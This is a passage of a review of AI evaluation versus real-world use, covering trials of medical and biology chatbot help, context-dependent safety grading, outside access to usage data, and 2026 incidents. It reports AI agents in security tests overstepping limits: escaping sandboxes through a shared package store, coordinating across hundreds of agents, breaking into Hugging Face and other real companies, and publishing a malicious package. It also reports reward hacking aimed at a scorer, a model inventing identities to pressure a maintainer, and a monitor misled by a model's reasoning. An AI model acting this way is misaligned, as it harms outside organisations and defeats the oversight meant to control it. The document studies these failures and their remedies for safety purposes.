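| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

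Participants also lost information between the conversation and their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The figures for conditions probably exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours whoever names more conditions. The course of action is a fairer comparison because everybody had to choose one option. On that measure, accuracy was at least 12 percentage points lower on average when people used the models, though the difference for Llama 3 was small enough to be due to chance. The models alone scored 56.3%, which is modest for systems that pass medical exams.

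Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, two common substitutes for a trial with people, would have predicted these results. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases participants scored below 20% where the model had scored above 80%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than real people. Their results for individual cases were only weakly related to people's choice of action and unrelated to the conditions people named.

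That is a reason to be cautious about any test that simulates users, including OpenAI's simulated mental health conversations. A model playing a patient will usually describe its symptoms clearly and take in the advice. But Bean and colleagues tested only one way of simulating patients, using GPT-4o.

The participants were not ill. They earned £2.25 and had less reason to read carefully than someone with a frightening headache, although a frightened person may also describe symptoms less clearly. All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would also do better. De Dombal's program also depended on what its users reported.

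### Novices in a biology laboratory

Bean's trial suggests that tests can overstate how much a model helps. If so, they might also overstate how much it helps someone do harm. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These tests mostly consisted of on-screen questions, but making a virus also takes practical skill.

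Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use.

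The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet with them. The second group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Staff assessed the samples without knowing who had used a model.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed them. Too few people succeeded in either group to tell whether the models made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

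The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

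On-screen tests have shown larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This is an increase by a factor of about 3.5. The paper describes novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The one test that showed no benefit required long written answers about virology. The participants and tasks differed from those in the laboratory trial, so the two estimates are only roughly comparable.

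Models may have helped less in the laboratory because they often gave wrong answers about the materials for one of the tasks, and novices could not easily recognise the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. In the medical trial, people similarly could not tell which of a model's suggestions to trust. This difficulty may therefore make chatbots less useful to inexperienced attackers as well as to patients.

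A health service that offers a chatbot to everyone needs to know how the average patient will do, but someone trying to prevent an attack is more worried about the most capable and persistent user, who might have more time, money or previous training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and point out that both models and people's skill in using them will improve. They left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the task harder in reality.

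Wrongly concluding that a model is safe could also do much more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard. The trial is therefore a good reason to stop treating benchmark scores as direct estimates of danger, but a weak reason to remove protections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. They registered their plan in advance, and an independent statistician carried out the randomisation.

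### The same advice for different users

A medical trial takes months, so researchers have also looked for faster ways to account for users when testing chatbots. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) kept the model's answers the same and changed what the grader knew about the person asking. For example, advice to try a week of fasting might be acceptable for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who takes insulin.

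The team collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a particular profile.

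For highly vulnerable users, the typical rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users of medium vulnerability, it fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. Ratings for the least vulnerable users stayed the same or rose.

To test whether users could solve this by saying more about themselves, the team added one, three or five personal details to each question. These were details that professionals considered important or that ordinary users said they would mention, and the two lists were largely the same. With more details, the ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below those from a grader that knew nothing about the user. Real users may reveal less than they say they would, since about half of the conversations that Bean and colleagues examined began with incomplete information.

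The study's main weakness is its grader, a model whose ratings Kempermann and colleagues did not check against those of human experts. Details of a user's poverty and illness might lower the grader's score whatever the advice. The researchers regard the similar pattern across three chatbots and two subjects as preliminary evidence that the grader is reliable, but the same grader rated every answer, so a bias in it could also produce that pattern. The study also used single questions, so the chatbots had no chance to ask about the user's circumstances before giving advice.

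The results are therefore stronger evidence that a safety score depends on who the user is assumed to be than that any of the three chatbots is unsafe. Most benchmarks don't state this assumption. A bank or hospital could make it explicit by describing its customers or patients to the grader, and could have experts check a sample of the ratings.

### Errors in both directions

More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in practice. It finds that tests often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. The results of both trials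 fit this finding.

Tests can also understate danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in tests. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could have dangerous abilities that nobody finds before release. A test that stops too soon can also miss a failure that appears only later in a long conversation, even if the model can't tell it is being tested.

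Developers therefore can't correct for the gap between tests and use by discounting every test result by the same amount. The assumption that models are always less capable in use than in tests might roughly hold for a novice in a laboratory but be badly wrong for a teenager who has been writing to a chatbot for three months.

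## 2026: AI agents under test that reached real systems

During some security tests in 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, AI agents broke into or attacked computer systems whose owners had nothing to do with the tests. These tests harmed outsiders directly, whereas a flawed trial of a medical chatbot can mislead people about how well the chatbot works but does not itself harm anyone outside the trial.

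### How a test comes to have victims

A chatbot under test produces text, which has no further effect unless a person acts on it. An agent is a model connected to tools. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next one, sometimes for many hours. An attack on a made-up company harms nobody if the computer is sealed off, but if someone has left a network connection open, the same command may reach a real company's server.

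Developers run security tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, so they usually switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that, in preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from the company's products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

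Developers also repeat these tests many times, so rare failures are likely to happen eventually but are hard to find. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, the model had broken into real organisations. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

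### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and had no direct internet access. They could fetch software from an internal package store, which became their main way out of the sandboxes.

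OpenAI's report traces the behaviour back to training runs in the spring:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent whose task required files it couldn't reach tries to get to the internet through the package store |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another in the store |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time, an internal team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
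| 26–27 June | Agents in a security test take administrator control of the store. An alert leads staff to the test, but the on-call responders advise that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the store. Staff discover the takeover and rebuild the store |
| 7–8 July | Security tests resume, and agents soon reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
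| 19–20 July | An alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure leads the company to connect its tests with the break-in |

Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, had announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had gained administrator control of a group of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

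Two staff members of METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the group.

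Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved. Agents also joined in more often when OpenAI let them work for longer, so the unsolved tasks may have mattered partly because they kept agents searching.

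OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents could already produce the required answers by a shortcut, but the agents' written reasoning showed that they expected the automated scorer to check their method. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer, which did not make that check. If this is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the main motive for the attack.

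The investigators read agents' reasoning and messages directly, which makes their account of the motive fairly strong. But they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit, so the account of what its staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI. The company could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though they say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

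### Anthropic's tests at a contractor

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found three incidents within days and a fourth in August. All four occurred in exercises built by Irregular, a company that Anthropic hired to create security tests. In each exercise, a model's task was to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of text.

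The instructions said there was no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abandon its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data |
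| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used one system's credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application |

At first, Anthropic regarded the three incidents it had found as closer to operational failures than model failures. It argued that the models had reason to think they were in a simulation, and it was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

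Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published six weeks later, is much less reassuring. Researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. Given clearer evidence that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still continued its attack unless that evidence was unambiguous. When researchers replayed the point where the internal research model had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour had probably been luck.

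In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In every harmful run, however, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. The simulation therefore can't establish how often the newer models would attack systems they identified as real.

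AISI's case is better evidence on this point for Mythos 5. In July, AISI deliberately gave the model internet access during a security test, and it tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, though the attack failed. AISI found that the model continued even when told its target was a real person unconnected with the test. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

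Kumari also lists a similar incident involving Meta's Muse Spark. These disclosures don't show how common such failures are, because they come from organisations that had a problem to report. METR (2026) said in August that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### What earlier research had covered

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda that used a cleaning robot as its example, anticipated much of this behaviour. The agents that tried to fool ExploitGym's scorer were reward hacking. The damage to Hugging Face resembles the robot's broken vase, because the test scored the agents' answers and did not count harm to outsiders. The agenda also warned about conditions unlike those in training. Anthropic suggests that its models may conclude too readily that they are in a simulation, because so many of their training exercises are simulations.

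Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives further evidence that reward hacking learned in training can spread to more dangerous behaviour. Researchers trained a model on 80 exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while Anthropic's ordinary models never did. However, Anthropic built the simulation only after the real attack.

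The 2016 agenda was right about the kinds of failure, but its categories are broad. Reward hacking, for example, includes both a robot switching off its camera and hundreds of agents attacking a company.

The Hugging Face attack also involved the two subjects on which Delaney and colleagues had found no published company papers: interacting AI systems, and limiting the damage from a model at odds with its developer. Other researchers may have studied these subjects.

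The amount of earlier research on configuring test environments, on contractors' duties and on notifying victims is harder to judge, because neither Delaney and colleagues nor Strauss and colleagues counted papers on these subjects separately. But some of the mistakes can be explained without a lack of research. In its report, OpenAI calls isolation and "least privilege" (giving each program only the access it needs) core security fundamentals, yet it had given many of its research workloads the same credential for the package store. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

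### Unused research or neglected organisations

One explanation for the incidents is that laboratory research had identified the dangers but the companies failed to apply it. ExploitGym had said some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI says it investigated this in its inquiry after the break-in. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same reckless behaviour and biased reasoning when it released earlier models.

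But the companies had applied some of this research, and it had not been enough. OpenAI says it had fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Some faulty exercises still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings as false alarms.

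The training of Mythos 5 is a clearer example of a company not using a remedy it had. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released it and later called leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, a version trained on more of these exercises scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. As with the flattering GPT-4o update, people's preference for a version was a poor guide to its safety. But the evidence against Anthropic's choice was weak at the time, so this is only partly an uptake gap.

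Another explanation is that researchers concentrated on the model and neglected the organisation around it. OpenAI's responders knew in June that agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand how significant this was before tests resumed. Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the network connection, but neither did so adequately. Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers who had similarly expected someone else in the supply chain to deal with harm.

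In April, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) had already reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had reached a restricted model through a contractor's systems. Although the claim was about people gaining access to a model, not a model reaching outside systems, it was still a reason to check how contractors had set up their systems.

Listing changes that might have prevented the incidents helps to compare these explanations:

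| Possible change | Who could have made it | Evidence that it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove tasks that no model could solve | OpenAI | Most tasks discussed in the agents' messages came from the unsolved set |
| Stop agents from reaching outside through shared services | OpenAI | The package store was their main route to the internet |
| Keep tests paused until staff understood the June alert | OpenAI | Staff already knew about the messages, but might not have found the next flaw |
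| Check that the network was closed | Anthropic or Irregular | Anthropic believes this would have prevented all four incidents |
| Keep the alignment exercises in training | Anthropic | More of them reduced biased reasoning in simulations |

For the tests at Irregular, the organisational explanation is stronger. Closing the connection would probably have prevented all four incidents, whereas better training would have made them less likely. At OpenAI, both the models and the organisation mattered. The company had tried to close the network, but its agents found flaws that nobody knew about. A developer can't rely on a sandbox alone if the model inside it is good at finding such flaws and likely to use them.

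Institutional separation explains little of what happened at OpenAI, which trained the models, ran the tests, hosted the package store and received the alerts. The division between its own teams explains more. Separation from a contractor helps explain the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but not why the incidents went unnoticed for so long, because Anthropic had the transcripts. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The earliest incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

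Both companies had watched everyday use of their models more closely than tests of them. OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding. Anthropic had spent months improving its security, and had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

### Pauses and new controls

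Anthropic stopped all its security tests on 23 July, the day it began searching its records. Four days later, it notified Irregular and the three organisations it had identified. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic also paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, and five days later it halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack.

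Anthropic then asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to follow a set of rules. Before each test, the organisation should confirm that the network is closed and that the task has a solution. It should first let the model try to escape under close human supervision, and have the model stop and report if it succeeds. Instructions should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a model that is told it has no access and then finds a connection may conclude that the connection is fake. A monitor should end any run that goes beyond the permitted targets.

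OpenAI restricted its research systems' network access and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and tests. After a serious alert, it now expects the teams on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, staff had confirmed that something was wrong and let the test continue. The new rule addresses that decision, but its value depends on whether staff follow it when a pause would delay an important model.

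Both companies also agreed to outside investigations. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially ran for eight weeks and gave METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents, a wider scope than Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR researchers had employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems by October.

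OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had already studied that attack in detail, so the claim doesn't show how well the system would recognise a different one. A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the malicious package incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

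## 2024 to 2026: ways of bringing evidence from use into research

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI monitored customers' use of their models more closely than their own tests, but little of what they saw reached anyone who could publish it. Since 2024, companies, universities and lawmakers have introduced or proposed several ways of passing this evidence on. These include software that summarises private conversations, trials with recruited participants, duties to report failures, and outside evaluators who work at the companies.

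### How Clio summarises conversations

Privacy makes chat logs hard to study, even for a developer's own staff. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to address this by having an AI model, rather than people, read the conversations. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how independent researchers can study conversations with Claude without reading them. A researcher writes a list of questions, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers each question for every conversation in a sample. The software groups similar answers to open questions into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. For multiple-choice or numerical questions, the software counts the answers. It then drops any cluster with too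 few conversations or accounts, and researchers see only the descriptions and counts.

Suppose a researcher asks what medical advice people want. One person asked about a headache after a fall, and another about a headache that won't go away. Clio might put both into a cluster labelled "deciding whether a headache needs urgent care" that contains 0.4% of the sample (an invented figure).

A result like this can expose a coverage gap by revealing a use that nobody had thought to test. It is less helpful for finding a transfer gap, because the label doesn't show whether Claude's advice was right or whether the person with the headache went to hospital.

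Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio is highly accurate, but its answers depend on how researchers word their questions, and mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however minor. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a researcher asks about users' attitudes to running, and Claude might classify someone who only asked for book recommendations as disliking running. The instructions for describing clusters also slightly favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option and not to draw conclusions about harm without one.

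Rare failures can disappear when conversations are grouped into clusters. Suppose a dangerous answer occurs once in 10,000 conversations and the minimum cluster size is 100. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 such answers, which would either be dropped or end up in a broader cluster. Software blogger Willison quotes a stated goal of having no cluster that represents fewer than 1,000 users. Excluding small clusters protects people with unusual problems but also hides unusual failures.

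Each study also draws a new random sample, so Clio can't track someone who starts a new conversation about the same chest pain every evening. OpenAI used a different kind of tool, a detector for particular problems, to estimate how many users show signs of suicidal intent. A detector can find rare cases, but only of problems the company already knows to look for.

### Three outside teams use Claude's data

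Strauss and colleagues have proposed giving outside researchers tiered access to companies' logs. Anthropic tried a limited form of outside access in 2026. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study, and Anthropic ran their questions on about 250,000 conversations per team. The teams received clusters and counts but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes these studies as probably the first public independent research on an AI company's own usage data.

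The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such tasks themselves. If the new result is right, tests made up of low-stakes questions miss a large part of actual use. However, the result relies on Claude's judgement of what counts as consequential.

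The other two teams have reported only early results. Researchers at Oxford found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed, though this doesn't show which caused which. METR is estimating how much time programmers save by using AI. Its method relies on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI, so METR compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study and found that the two were correlated.

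These projects show that outsiders can learn something new from usage data, but none was mainly about safety failures. The samples also excluded Anthropic's API customers and its Team and Enterprise accounts. A hospital chatbot built on the API would not have appeared in the data, so the pilot did not address the separation between developer and deployer.

The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff work. The partnerships began in February, and Anthropic published the first results in August. Its staff reviewed every cluster by hand, and its lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the final questions. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions on Claude's data over several weeks. External teams couldn't do this, so they practised on *WildChat*, the public collection of conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic removed one question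 from the Oxford results because it suspected that poor wording had made the answers misleading.

Companies usually object to outside access on grounds of privacy, trade secrets and legal liability. The pilot offers some evidence on privacy. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters, and they couldn't. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

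The other two objections are harder to judge, because Anthropic assessed the legal risks itself and could review results for confidential information. It also removed or edited clusters covering about 3% to 4% of conversations in each study, mostly because they described how users had got round its safeguards. Publishing those details could help other people do the same, but researchers who study safeguards would want them. Apart from these reviews and a check for accuracy, the agreements left the teams free to publish results that Anthropic might dislike.

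Researchers who test a public model without permission may lose their accounts for breaking its terms of use, and access programmes don't protect them. Some researchers have asked developers for a "safe harbour", a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith. That would make independent testing safer for researchers, but it wouldn't give them any logs.

### Tests made from real requests and incidents

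Developers can also use records of real conversations to write better tests. Weidinger and colleagues see some promise in this and describe how it could work. Suppose a developer finds through monitoring that its model writes working code that users often misunderstand and misapply. The developer could then test new models for how readable their code is, as well as whether it runs.

Anthropic has also used Clio to help test which kinds of work a model prefers. *Clio*, an entry in an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists 3,600 tasks that Anthropic used in the test. Clusters of real use informed 3,170 of them.

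OpenAI has described a more direct method called production evaluations. It takes past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, has a new model regenerate the last answer, and grades the result. A model should find such a test harder to recognise because the conversation really happened. But the user isn't there to respond to the new answer, so the method can't show how the conversation would have continued. It can also be used only by someone who has the conversations, usually the developer.

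Outsiders can start from public incident reports instead. For *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026), Kong searched two incident databases and found 90 relevant incidents involving children. Thirteen of these concerned education and described someone using an AI system. Kong gave a small language model the title and description of each of the 13 and had it write five harmful requests that the user might have made. This produced 65 harmful requests, to which Kong added 65 harmless ones.

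Three versions of Llama Guard, a guardrail model from Meta, caught only 48% to 51% of the unsafe requests. All three missed a request for the answers to science questions before an exam. Of the 65 unsafe requests, 37 were about cheating, which many people would not expect a safety filter to block. Kong acknowledges that the definition of unsafe content is vague and recommends involving teachers.

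The study gives stronger evidence that the method is quick and inexpensive than that the filters are dangerous. All 65 unsafe requests came from 13 incidents, and nobody checked them against what pupils had written. Kong's method could turn a newly reported failure into a test within days, which would help close coverage gaps. Its tests would also reflect the preferences of the journalists whose stories fill the databases.

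### Field tests with recruited users

A test made from old conversations can't show how people act on a new answer. Researchers need participants to study that, but few have used them. According to Weidinger and colleagues, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with the systems.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system under partly controlled conditions. Participants would return over days or weeks, because people adapt to a tool over time. Researchers would assign them to groups at random and record what they did as well as what the system wrote.

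The medical trial by Bean and colleagues and the biology trial by Hong and colleagues already meet some of these requirements. They are the best evidence that such studies can find transfer gaps, because each produced results that on-screen tests would not have predicted.

This work can also be slow. The models in the medical trial were old by the time the results appeared. Schwartz and colleagues wanted shared testing centres to make such trials easier, because they saw no existing infrastructure for studying AI's longer-term effects. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology has run a pilot called ARIA, which combines tests of models with attacks by testers and trials with ordinary users.

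*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a more detailed plan from FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University. FRAME would give the same tasks to a panel of people and to a scripted program. If the scripted runs succeeded at 90% of the tasks and the panel at 60% (invented figures), the 30-point difference would be an estimate of the transfer gap. FRAME would also record when people ignored the AI's answer, corrected it or gave up, which could help explain the difference.

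FRAME would recreate a hospital's routines with invented tasks and recruit suitable participants, such as qualified nurses, instead of using the hospital's own records. This avoids most of the privacy problem, but the invented tasks could leave out something important about the ward. Some dangers are too serious to reproduce. Schwartz and Waters give the example of severe emotional dependence on AI, which researchers can't ethically induce in volunteers. FRAME would instead study milder situations that might work in a similar way.

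FRAME aims to eventually replace some participants with simulated users based on how its panels behaved. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did much better than real people, so FRAME would need to check its simulations against new participants whenever the model or task changed.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* reports no trial results and defers the exact formulas for its measures, so it doesn't yet show that FRAME's approach works. Under FRAME's plan, organisations would pay to sponsor trials of the systems they use but would not control the methods or what FRAME publishes. Sponsors could still influence which questions get attention, and a patients' association may not be able to afford a trial.

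Even conventional testing can be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large set of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 for access to the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Field tests add the cost of recruitment and supervision.

### Duties to report failures

Other industries have used reports of failures to improve what they test. Weidinger and colleagues describe an American database of medical device failures that revealed problems that depended on patients' race, a finding that informed new guidelines on including different groups in early trials. In car safety, attention moved from drivers' mistakes to seat belts and how well a vehicle protects its occupants, and European rules later added protection for pedestrians and cyclists. By the early 1980s, monitoring by the American road safety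 agency had led manufacturers to recall millions of vehicles and tyres.

The regulators in these examples could demand information and force companies to act on it. A reporting duty can therefore help with uptake gaps as well as coverage gaps, provided someone has the power to follow up on the reports.

California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, normally within 15 days. The definition centres on catastrophic risk and loss of control, so it would normally exclude a case where a hospital chatbot wrongly tells a patient to rest. The office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but these may be too general for researchers to reconstruct what went wrong.

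The EU's AI Act covers harm of a more everyday kind. It requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and organisations that use these systems to tell the provider about any serious incidents they identify. That would create the missing channel for reports from the ward to the software firm. But most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and a chatbot sold to answer questions about appointments might not count as high-risk.

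Companies may hold records of many more failures than the public has heard about. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That figure is an allegation and depends on what the state counts as an incident, but detailed public accounts exist for only a few.

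### Evaluators inside the companies

After the break-ins, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outsiders look for problems. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Altman said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

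Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had started work there. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. They can't see customer data, legally protected exchanges with lawyers or the design of the models, though Anthropic says it may share design details for a strong reason. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove passages that fall into narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts went too far.

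OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
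| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is less than Altman promised. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

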